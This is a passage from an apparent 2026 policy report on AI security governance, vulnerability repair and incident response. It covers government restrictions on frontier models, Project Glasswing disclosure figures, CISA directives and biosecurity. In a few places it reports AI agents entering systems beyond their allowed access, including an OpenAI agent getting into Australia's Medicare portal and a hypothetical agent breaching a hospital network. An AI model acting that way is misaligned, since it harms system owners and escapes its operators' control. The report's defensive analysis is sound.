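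It is also unclear how much control the government had over who got the model. OpenAI said it had shared its partners' details with the authorities. But chief executive Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. Altman said publicly that he supported extensive safety testing but didn't like the government picking customers. OpenAI did not name the partners, and the administration's criteria for choosing them were unclear.

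OpenAI expected wider access "in the coming weeks", and the administration later approved the release. The company had argued that this level of government oversight should not become permanent, because it would keep useful tools from businesses, security professionals and foreign partners. The delay was less disruptive than the Anthropic order because it came before launch, so nobody lost a product they were already using.

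OpenAI described the delay as a response to a request, so in principle it could have refused. But the government had just shut down a competitor's models. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* described the two cases side by side while Fable was still offline. Three weeks earlier, *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a LessWrong post, had predicted that companies would not feel free to decline the government's voluntary reviews and called the scheme a licensing requirement in practice. OpenAI's experience supports that prediction, although one case can't show how the government would treat a company that refused.

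### The available legal powers

The federal government has several powers it could use against a dangerous model or the people misusing it, but Congress designed most of them for other purposes.

| Power | What officials can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Require a licence before a company gives foreigners access to a model | Don't directly restrict American users and can't recall downloaded weights |
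| Procurement | Set conditions in contracts or stop buying from a company | Have little effect on a company that doesn't want government business |
| Criminal law | Prosecute people who use AI to break into computers or commit fraud | Usually applies after the harm, and prosecutors have to prove intent |
| Defense Production Act | Put government orders ahead of other customers' and demand information from industry | Congress wrote it to increase production, not to block dangerous products |
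| Executive Order 14409, section 3 | Invite developers to share models before release | Participation is voluntary |

Americans lost access to Fable under the export controls only because Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. A company that could reliably separate users by nationality might have kept serving American customers, including criminals. The controls also do not restrict Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

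Governments can also use their buying power in disputes that have little to do with biological or cyber threats. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed about using AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to The AZB. If a company thinks officials are pursuing a grievance, it will trust their next safety warning less.

Section 4 of the order directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. This is easier to apply to a criminal gang than to an AI agent that acts without instructions. If such an agent enters a hospital's network, prosecutors may struggle to find a person who intended the intrusion.

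The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report their test results, and a later president could do the same. In a biological emergency, the act would be more useful for its original purpose of getting suppliers to put urgent government orders first.

#### The clause against licensing

Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for the clause in section 3 of Executive Order 14409 that disclaims compulsory licensing, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and industry leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026).

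The clause only limits how officials may interpret one section of the order, so it is narrower than a ban on licensing. Section 5, as published in the Federal Register, preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore require export licences for Anthropic's models ten days after the president signed the order. Congress could also create a licensing system at any time.

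### What the European Commission can order

The European Union has written a clearer procedure into law. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, and if those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to a serious risk.

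If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary, and can fine a developer that doesn't comply. These powers cover both biological and cyber risks. The developer has a chance to respond and to offer binding commitments, and can challenge a decision in court.

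This is much closer to the process Anthropic asked for in June, when it said governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law. It would probably be slower than the American order, which took effect within hours. The order on Fable also cut off European customers. The Commission has no control over American export decisions, so Europe's new powers could not have restored their access.

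### The coordinators

In the United States, the president has asked several bodies to coordinate work on AI security. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, assigns the first set of roles. Its main purpose is to get advanced AI into military and intelligence agencies faster, while keeping the systems reliable and under control. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) notes that the Department of War had agreed in May to put eight companies' AI on its classified networks.

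According to Horizon, the memorandum calls for the NSA's AI Security Center to help willing companies protect their technology, including with joint security exercises and staff vetting. The Director of National Intelligence leads the study of foreign AI, the Energy Department supports secure computing and testing, and the State Department helps plan how to work with allies. The memorandum also calls for a reserve of outside experts.

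The memorandum does not mention the Commerce Department, and Executive Order 14409 gives no task to the department's export-control bureau. Yet a week after Trump signed the memorandum, the department made the year's most disruptive decision about an AI model. People who had used the two documents to plan for an AI emergency would not have expected the decision to come from Commerce.

#### The Super Intelligence Force

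The Super Intelligence Force has more senior members. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Under Secretary of War Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. According to the Hindustan Times, Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, while Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

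The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. If its 120-day deadline runs from then, its report is due around 12 February 2027. The report will go to Trump and Wiles and will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation.

At the same meeting, the task force commissioned a separate study from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists its subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of models. This puts biology on the agenda alongside hacking, which Executive Order 14409 did not do. Sacks co-chairs the advisers' council, whose members include technology executives. Their expertise is useful, but a study of whether their industry needs stricter rules should also have reviewers with no stake in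 the answer.

The task force can bring together officials who have legal powers, but it makes recommendations rather than rules. It can also get voluntary commitments from companies. At its meeting on 3 December, officials and representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed the voluntary accord that the industry had signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that each company would aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the same date.

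These deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has done what it promised. But the published commitments don't specify what will happen if it hasn't, or which official could stop a model whose controls had failed.

#### The Justice Department's task force

The Attorney General or his designees lead the Justice Department's task force, which includes representatives of the FBI and the department's National Security Division, according to National Law Review (2026). The task force will recommend enforcement priorities and coordinate prosecutors in different offices. It will also advise on legislation and write guidance on how to prosecute AI-related crimes and assess companies' safeguards.

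If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they seek to open an AI case and again before they bring charges. They don't appear to need its approval, but the extra step is likely to slow investigations, according to the National Law Review. That delay may be acceptable in a complex fraud case, but during a live intrusion the FBI would need to start work without waiting for a discussion in Washington.

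#### Two warnings from one agency

The NSA's two statements on the cryptography discoveries show how an agency's authority affects its warnings. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the more urgent statement was mainly for operators and suppliers of classified and military networks, whose security the NSA oversees. In it, the NSA told them to find and remove several encryption methods.

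This partly reconciles the two messages. The military can justify upgrading its networks urgently at a lower level of risk because a successful spy could do exceptional damage. But Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reported the notice as a warning to businesses too, so they had to decide which message to follow.

### Discretion or standing authority

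The administration fears that regulation would slow American developers and cause the country to lose its lead in AI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September Vance promoted working with AI companies rather than regulating them. A licensing office could delay models that defenders need, and Chinese companies would not have to wait for its decisions. Models also change faster than federal agencies can write rules, so a threshold could be obsolete by the time it took effect.

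Critics want Congress to give an agency lasting powers. Representative Lori Trahan said the Super Intelligence Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections. A president can dissolve a task force at any time, and companies can leave a voluntary scheme. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that lawmakers consider whether to require tests before release, and how the Anthropic order might affect companies' willingness to cooperate.

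The decisions of June 2026 weaken the argument that a country avoids heavy regulation by choosing not to create a licensing system. Anthropic lost its best products overnight, and OpenAI had to delay a launch without knowing exactly how long. A business may prefer a published rule, even a strict one, to an unpredictable request.

A law could let a named official suspend a model briefly in an emergency, without requiring permission for every model. The official would have to show the company the evidence within a day or two. The suspension would end automatically unless the official justified an extension, and the company could appeal. Security agencies could still keep sensitive evidence from the public. The hard part would be writing a threshold that covers serious biological and cyber threats without giving officials an excuse to interfere with any model they dislike.

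The bills Congress was discussing in summer 2026 were more modest. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law and order a study of whether it needs more authority. The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license private auditors, but developers wouldn't have to follow the auditors' recommendations. According to Transformer, either bill would make CAISI harder to sideline, but neither would clearly give it the power to stop a release.

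### A classified centre for sharing threats

Some of the confusion in June arose because the government and Anthropic were working from different facts. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026), a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where both sides could share secret information. Hersman would start with biology because government and AI companies have no established channel for sharing information about biological threats, whereas cyber defenders already have ways to share information about theirs.

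The centre would assess threats, test models in classified facilities and pass on warnings in a crisis. Companies would send it suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and test findings, but not logs that identify users. In return, they would learn more about what hostile groups are trying to do. A small number of company employees would hold security clearances, and analysts would prepare less sensitive versions of their reports for everyone else.

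The idea fits some biological threats well. Suppose a developer notices several accounts asking about the same difficult step in growing a pathogen. The questions might come from students, but an intelligence agency might know that a foreign weapons programme is stuck on that step. A centre with both pieces of information could recognise the danger and help the developer build a classifier to block similar requests.

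Current law can discourage this kind of sharing. Hersman explains that a company may break export rules by passing on findings that could help someone make a weapon, so its lawyers may decide that it is safer not to share them. Competitors that pool information may also risk violating antitrust law. The centre could make the rules clearer by specifying who may receive which information, although Congress might have to change some export laws.

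The centre would have helped less in June 2026. It might have shown officials and Anthropic the same demonstration of the jailbreak and given them a common estimate of the danger. But another technical body could end up with as little influence as CAISI unless the officials making the decision had to consider its advice.

Hersman's proposed firewalls also need more detail. They would bar the centre from sharing company information for punitive regulation or law enforcement, because companies would otherwise be reluctant to cooperate. But the centre's analysts would have to tell the police if they learned that a customer was about to release a pathogen, so there would need to be an exception for urgent threats to life. There would also need to be a rule on whether the Commerce Department could use a company's report to justify an export order, because that is probably what developers have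 feared most since June.

Hersman wants companies to help govern the centre, which could make them more willing to join. However, they shouldn't vote on its assessments of their own models. The Congressional Research Service warned that attackers would want to steal sensitive model details and threat data collected in government systems. A small centre that began with biological threats would be easier to protect and evaluate than one that tried to cover everything.

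### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Some incidents will cross borders before the governments involved understand them. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

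The channel could be most useful when an AI agent causes an incident that looks like an attack by a state. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect American intelligence. Quickly sending a message that identified the agent and explained how to stop it could prevent retaliation. But China might not believe the message, so the United States would need to offer evidence such as logs.

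A communication channel between governments is useful only if officials answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments would do better to agree in advance which incidents they must report, how soon they must report them, and which named officials will answer.

The American side would also have to learn of an incident in time. When an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, the company took at least ten days to tell the Australian government, even though Australia is a close American ally. A similar delay after an intrusion into a Chinese system could leave American officials denying an incident that an American company already knew about.

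## Finding and repairing software flaws before attackers use them

Fixing a software flaw protects everyone who installs the fix, whichever AI model the attacker has, while restricting a model stops protecting people once the restriction fails or an unrestricted model can do the same thing. Since April 2026, AI has made finding flaws much faster. But fixing them still depends on people, many of them volunteers, and on installing the repaired software on machines whose owners may not know that anything is wrong.

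### One flaw from discovery to installation

One of the flaws Claude Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an open-source library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity, and make a fake bank site look genuine. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model built a working attack that exploited the flaw.

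A model's findings may be false alarms, so the next step is to check them. Anthropic sends many of them to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each problem and judge how serious it is. By 22 May 2026, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were real flaws, but only 1,094 deserved a high or critical rating. A team that trusted the model's ratings would have treated hundreds of less serious flaws as urgent.

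Anthropic or one of the firms then reports the flaw privately to the maintainers, who look after the code. By convention, the finder keeps the details secret for up to 90 days while the maintainers write, test and release a patch. The maintainers of wolfSSL had released their patch by 22 May.

A patch doesn't protect a device until someone installs it. Manufacturers build libraries like wolfSSL into their products, so a router maker, for example, would have to add the patched version to its software, check that the router still works and send out an update, which the router's owner would then have to install. If the company no longer supports that router, the owner may never get an update.

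Installing fixes can be difficult even for professionals. In November 2026, researchers disclosed Java4Shell, a flaw in the software that runs Java programs. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explained that administrators have to replace that software everywhere it is installed, including the copies packaged inside individual applications. Tools that look for outdated libraries won't find the flaw.

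Java4Shell also shows how private disclosure can fail. The research firm Calif had planned to wait for a coordinated release, but details leaked and the firm disclosed the flaw early, on 17 November. Java's developers released fixes that afternoon. The same thing had happened to Calif a month earlier with a flaw in PHP.

### Where AI speeds repair

AI can both find flaws and write patches for them. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a code-scanning product for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic thinks these repairs went faster than repairs to open-source software largely because the businesses were fixing their own code. They could approve changes themselves, whereas an outsider who finds a flaw in an open-source project has to wait for a volunteer to review the report.

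Someone still has to make sure that a patch works and doesn't break anything else. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strongest results for AI-assisted repair came from pilots and controlled settings rather than wide use. It also cited some experts' warning that AI-written code introduces new vulnerabilities more than 10% of the time.

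Software companies are now deciding how much testing they can skip. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reported that Canonical, which develops the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers install AI-written security patches before its engineers finish reviewing them. A bad patch can do as much damage as an attack. Hackaday relayed a Reuters report in which experts and US officials linked rushed patches to recent outages at airlines and banks.

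More time doesn't always prevent a faulty fix from causing an outage. In July, Microsoft installed a fix containing a bug that got worse on servers with more processor cores. The company had tested the fix on smaller machines, and it caused no trouble for more than three months. In November, it caused a worldwide Microsoft 365 outage. At the worst point, more than 80% of the affected type of server had stopped responding.

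But waiting to install a patch has also become more dangerous. Attackers can work out what a patch fixes by comparing the old and new versions of the program, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Google's security teams found at least one criminal or state operation in which AI turned a newly released patch into a working attack without human help. An organisation that spends two weeks testing a patch may therefore be vulnerable to a publicly known flaw for nearly all of that time.

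#### Shorter deadlines for disclosure

Researchers who look for flaws have responded by shortening the time they keep them secret. Project Zero, a Google team that helped make 90 days the norm, used to allow up to 30 more days after a patch so users could install it. It is dropping the extra time and will cut the basic deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days if they are high or critical severity and 45 days otherwise. It reasons that if one model can find a flaw, others increasingly can too.

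A shorter deadline puts useful pressure on a large company that has been slow to assign engineers, but it is harder to justify for volunteers. Some maintainers have already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they can't keep up. If they miss the new deadline, publication will give attackers the details of an unfixed flaw.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public in April because it lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. On 7 April it instead launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that maintain widely used software. Anthropic (2026) named Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the founding members. About 50 partners had access at first, and Anthropic announced roughly 150 more on 2 June.

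The first partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 that serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has not published a total for how many of the flaws the partners found are now fixed, so Mozilla's result may not be typical.

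Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself and publishes running totals of reports and patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gave the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic updated them on 2 November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
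| Patched by maintainers, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 150 reports and released about 23 patches a week. The gap between reports and patches can no longer be explained by many of the 90-day periods having only just begun, as Anthropic could reasonably say in May. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of the flaws reported by then would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

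Some of the reports that haven't led to a patch may not need one. Anthropic had sent more than 1,100 of the reports in the May total without independent checks, so some are probably false alarms. Maintainers may also decide that some bugs aren't worth fixing, or fix them without telling anyone. Anthropic reported in May that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but this figure may well leave out bugs that hadn't been patched yet.

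#### How critics read the numbers

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. The dashboard shows 629, though the two counts may not measure the same thing. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it could trace to Anthropic. It concluded that the project had produced less than its publicity suggested.

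The exploitation figure doesn't establish whether Glasswing prevented much harm. There would be few known attacks if defenders fixed flaws before attackers found them, and also if most of the flaws were of little use to attackers. Some attacks go unnoticed as well.

VulnCheck counted more than 1,600 findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, nearly eight times as many as were marked as fixed. Some of the work spent on duplicates was wasted. But if they arose because other people found the same flaws, as VulnCheck suggests, attackers could find them too. The maintainers of OpenSSH, which administrators use to control computers remotely, have also seen researchers independently find bugs that AI tools had already identified.

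In October, Anthropic introduced a scanner that maintainers can run on their own projects. This avoids the queue for outside review, but VulnCheck argues that it leaves maintainers to validate the findings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. The security firms confirmed 94% of reviewed findings, a much higher share, though one project is a small sample.

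Outsiders can't easily check the rest. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic's ledger partly addresses this. Before it is safe to publish the details of a flaw, Anthropic lists a hash, a string of characters calculated from those details. Once the details are published, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches the one listed. A match proves that Anthropic had the finding when it listed the hash, but not that the finding mattered.

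### Why the order of repairs matters more than the backlog

Suppose an organisation learns of 500 valid flaws a week and can repair 300. The backlog grows by 200 a week:

backlog after 13 weeks = 13 × (500 − 300) = 2,600

If the organisation repairs flaws in the order they arrive, a flaw reported at the end of that period will wait almost nine weeks. Raising repairs to 500 a week would stop the backlog growing but wouldn't reduce it. To clear it in another 13 weeks, the organisation would have to repair 700 a week.

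But the size of the backlog is a poor measure of danger. Suppose attackers are likely to use 25 of the 500 flaws each week on systems they can reach. If the organisation repairs flaws in order of arrival, about 130 of these dangerous flaws will be unrepaired after 13 weeks. If it can recognise them and repair them first, none will be left, even though the backlog will still be 2,600.

Even imperfect ranking helps. If the organisation recognises only 20 of the 25 dangerous flaws each week and the other five wait with the ordinary flaws, about 27 dangerous flaws will remain in the backlog. The organisation will still have reduced the number by nearly 80%, without hiring anyone or repairing anything faster.

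Real attacks are similarly concentrated on a small share of flaws. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in its November release, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025, but only one was reportedly under attack at the time. According to Hackaday, about 95,000 flaws had received public catalogue numbers by mid-November, and CISA had added only about 200 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. VulnCheck's broader count of exploited flaws for the year is 1,363, a little over 1% of those published.

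CISA's list is a sensible place to start, but a flaw gets on it only after someone has noticed an attack. A suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a zero-day vulnerability in VMware's server-management software for more than two months before a fix was available. Defenders therefore have to consider exposure as well as past attacks when ranking flaws. A serious flaw in an email server that anyone on the internet can reach should usually be fixed before the same kind of flaw in a machine with no outside connection.

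### What Executive Order 14409 delivered

Section 2 of the June order gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening government and private systems. It required CISA to issue binding directives to civilian agencies and help smaller operators get defensive tools, and it required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws.

#### CISA's shorter deadlines

Within eight days, on 10 June, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which replaced two older sets of deadlines. According to the software company Automox, agencies previously had 15 days to patch certain flaws in internet-connected systems and about two weeks for anything on CISA's list of exploited flaws. They now have three days to patch the most dangerous flaws and can leave less dangerous ones until later.

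The new deadlines depend on whether attackers can reach the affected system, whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers could automate the exploit and how much control it would give them. Tenable (2026), another security company, counts 16 tiers. For the most dangerous tier, agencies also have to look for signs that an intruder has already got in. The system is close to the ranking in the example above, and the government was using it by mid-October, when CISA gave agencies three days to deal with exploited flaws in products from Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and Ahsay (Help Net Security, *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products*, 2026).

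The directive binds only federal civilian agencies. CISA told them to review their contracts with companies that run government systems, and encouraged everyone else to adopt similar practices. A hospital can adopt the same deadlines, but the directive doesn't provide the staff to meet them. A three-day deadline may also be too long if AI can use a new patch to develop an attack within hours.

#### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

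The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it jointly with companies that volunteer. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) quotes an official who said it would stop organisations wasting resources by each scanning for and fixing the same flaws. Engineers from industry and government would validate the flaws, decide which were most urgent and fix them.

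Gold Eagle is aimed at the right problem, since people who can check and repair flaws are scarcer than reports of them. If three companies find the same bug with similar models, one combined report would save the maintainers two investigations. But Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw. At the launch, the administration also didn't specify which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). That protection matters because a central list of confirmed, unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to an attacker.

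CISA and the Treasury later launched software under the same name. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) explained that the software takes in vulnerability reports, helps validate them and removes duplicates. Qualifying reports then go into CISA's existing system for coordinating private disclosure. The agency replaced that system with a more automated version on 17 September.

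When the White House launched Gold Eagle, it claimed that the programme was already collecting flaws and helping to deploy patches. A month later, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations set priorities. By December, the government did not appear to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle had validated or helped to repair, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was reducing the backlog or just adding another place to send reports.

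#### Banks and smaller operators

Large banks have had the government's attention since the spring. At a Senate hearing the day after the order came out, Senator Mark Warner told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a purely voluntary scheme would put the banking system at risk. Bessent defended the order and said later in the hearing that he had brought together executives from AI developers and the country's largest banks, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

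Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities are in a weaker position. The order directs CISA to "facilitate access" for them to defensive tools and, where appropriate, covered frontier models. It doesn't specify how many operators should get access or who should pay. Public accounts of Directive 26-04 and Gold Eagle don't describe a programme to provide this access, so this looks like the least developed part of section 2.

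Project Glasswing's expansion added organisations in power, water and healthcare, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small-town water company won't reach that scale, but it could still benefit if its software supplier joined, because the supplier could fix a flaw once for all its customers.

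That may be the better approach for many small operators. A hospital with no security staff couldn't do much with a list of 400 flaws in software it didn't write. It needs updates that install easily, someone to check that they don't disrupt patient care, and money to replace equipment that no longer gets updates.

### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that they expected frontier models to transform hacking and defence within months rather than years, sooner than industry anticipated. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* noted that the statement cited no classified evidence and largely matched what outside experts had been saying.

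NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) advises organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet, install patches faster, deal with old systems that no longer get updates, limit and protect access to important systems, and rehearse their response to an attack. The agencies acknowledge that none of this advice is new.

The advice is still useful because most of it doesn't depend on knowing which flaw an attacker will use. In October, attackers forced the refrigeration in around 700 French supermarkets into defrost. VulnCheck later found 14 flaws in one of the affected families of controllers, any of which could give an attacker complete control. Patching all 14 would take time, but blocking access to the controllers from the internet would make them much harder to attack in the meantime.

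Extra layers of protection help in the same way. In November, someone planted malicious code in a tool that 178 organisations, including the BBC and CNN, used on their websites. At least 24 of the affected sites had a security policy that blocked the harmful part of the code, whether or not the site's owners knew about the flaw. At least 68 had no such policy.

The statement is weakest on how organisations should pay for these improvements. It treats cybersecurity as a responsibility of boards and executives, which makes sense for a large company. But a local utility may know it should replace an industrial controller from the 1990s and still not have the money. CSIS recommends that Congress fund repairs for small businesses, local utilities and open-source projects.

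### How long a head start lasts

Giving defenders a powerful model first is useful only if they can repair important flaws before attackers get something similar. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best private ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, which is roughly how long defenders have. Counting from Glasswing's launch on 7 April, an open-weight model comparable to the first version of Mythos Preview would have been due between early August and early November 2026.

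The estimate covers a whole field, so it can't be used to predict when any one model will appear. CyberScoop put the usual gap at 6 to 8 months. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Kimi K3, whose weights were due out in July, could already complete UK AISI's simulated corporate attack, though less often than Mythos Preview.

Given these dates, the slow pace of open-source repairs is worrying. On 2 November, almost seven months after the launch, at least 60% of the flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May still had no known patch. The head start seems to have worked much better for organisations like Mozilla, which can fix their own code, than for volunteers who received reports from others. Extending the head start by a month or two would help less than paying more people to review and repair open-source software.

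Restricted access also creates risks. Every additional partner has employees who could leak a flaw or misuse the model, and the two leaks of Calif's research show that information about software flaws doesn't always stay secret. A smaller group would reduce this risk but leave out more defenders. Restricting access also gives an AI company considerable influence over which businesses and countries get protection first. Anthropic's second group of partners came from more than 15 countries, which leaves most of the world without direct access.

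On balance, the case for early access is strong. Without it, defenders and attackers would have gained the same ability on the same day, and either could have found Mozilla's 271 flaws. The risk of leaks is a reason to require good security from partners, as Anthropic says it does. Unequal access is harder to solve, because the organisations that most need help are often the least able to use a model safely. They depend on their suppliers and the government to turn the findings into updates they can install.

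### After an attacker gets in

Some attackers will get in before anyone finds or fixes the flaw, and patching it is then only the first step. In one case, attackers combined three flaws to take over Ivanti Connect Secure devices, which let employees reach an office network from home, and searched for passwords and the keys to encrypted disks. Ivanti's patches fixed the flaws, but an attacker with a stolen password could still log in as an employee.

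CISA added two of the flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 30 October. It gave agencies three days to fix one of them and check for signs of a break-in, and two weeks to fix the other (Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026)). Volexity, the security firm that discovered the attack, published indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and suspicious files that other organisations can search for. Sharing the findings from one victim's investigation helps protect many other organisations, including those that could not afford their own.

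Those traces may become less useful as attackers adopt AI, because a model can quickly rewrite a malicious program so that it no longer matches a published description. Descriptions of what the intruder did should stay useful longer, because an attacker will probably still need to steal passwords and move to other machines.

Organisations also have to isolate affected systems so that the intruder can't spread. Disconnecting a hospital's records system could stop an attack, but it could also prevent doctors from seeing what medicines a patient takes. Someone with authority over patient care needs to decide beforehand which systems staff can disconnect without asking, because an attacking AI agent may act before a committee can meet.

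Acting quickly can also destroy evidence. The security company Rapid7 advised Ivanti's customers to save a device's memory and logs, where possible, before restarting it, because a restart can erase traces of the attack. It also warned that the intruders could evade Ivanti's checking tool, so a clean result didn't prove that a device was safe. Cisco gave similar advice about its email product in October. An attacker with full control of a device can delete evidence on it, so investigators should check logs stored elsewhere.

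To restore services, victims rebuild their systems from clean backups and replace any passwords the intruder may have seen. The backups have to be older than the break-in. In the VMware case, attackers had been exploiting the flaw since at least early September, so a victim that restored a backup from October could have restored the intruder's access too. Older backups are safer but leave out more of the victim's recent work, and investigators may need several days to work out which one to use.

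The order in which services return also needs planning, because some depend on others in ways that nobody notices until something fails. During Microsoft's November outage, a dosing system at a German hotel put too much chlorine in a swimming pool. The safety system sent a warning by email, which never arrived, and four guests went to hospital. A rehearsal without email might have revealed that the alarm had no other way to reach staff.

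## Containing a biological attack and producing countermeasures

Once a laboratory confirms a suspicious pathogen, health officials have to protect people long before a vaccine exists, and often before anyone knows how the disease spreads. They must find out what the pathogen does, warn hospitals, protect health workers, limit the spread and release any stockpiled medicines that might work. Meanwhile, scientists start developing tests, drugs and vaccines, which regulators must authorise before factories and clinics can supply them.

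### The first days

A pathogen's genetic sequence identifies its relatives and may suggest which drugs will work. Eighteen British hospital sites use sequencing to diagnose severe respiratory illness. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) implementation report puts the average time to diagnosis at seven hours, compared with two to three days for standard tests.

Predicting how a pathogen will behave from its sequence is much harder. In *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, Feldman and Feldman (2025) tested three AI tools on 13 pairs of viral and human proteins that are known to interact. Each tool missed four to six pairs. All three also missed four mutant versions of a COVID-19 protein that laboratory tests had shown could bind to human cells. The sample is small, but officials would be unwise to relax precautions based on a software prediction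 that a new virus can't infect people. They also need to know how the disease spreads and how many people become seriously ill, which they can learn only from patients and experiments.

Health authorities need to warn hospitals before an outbreak is fully understood, and tell doctors which symptoms to look for, which samples to take, how to isolate a patient and whom to call. The CDC sent its first COVID-19 alert on 8 January 2020, eight days after the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the outbreak, and told doctors to ask patients about travel to Wuhan. After a deliberate release, people might fall ill in several cities without having travelled to the same place, so doctors would have to rely more on symptoms.

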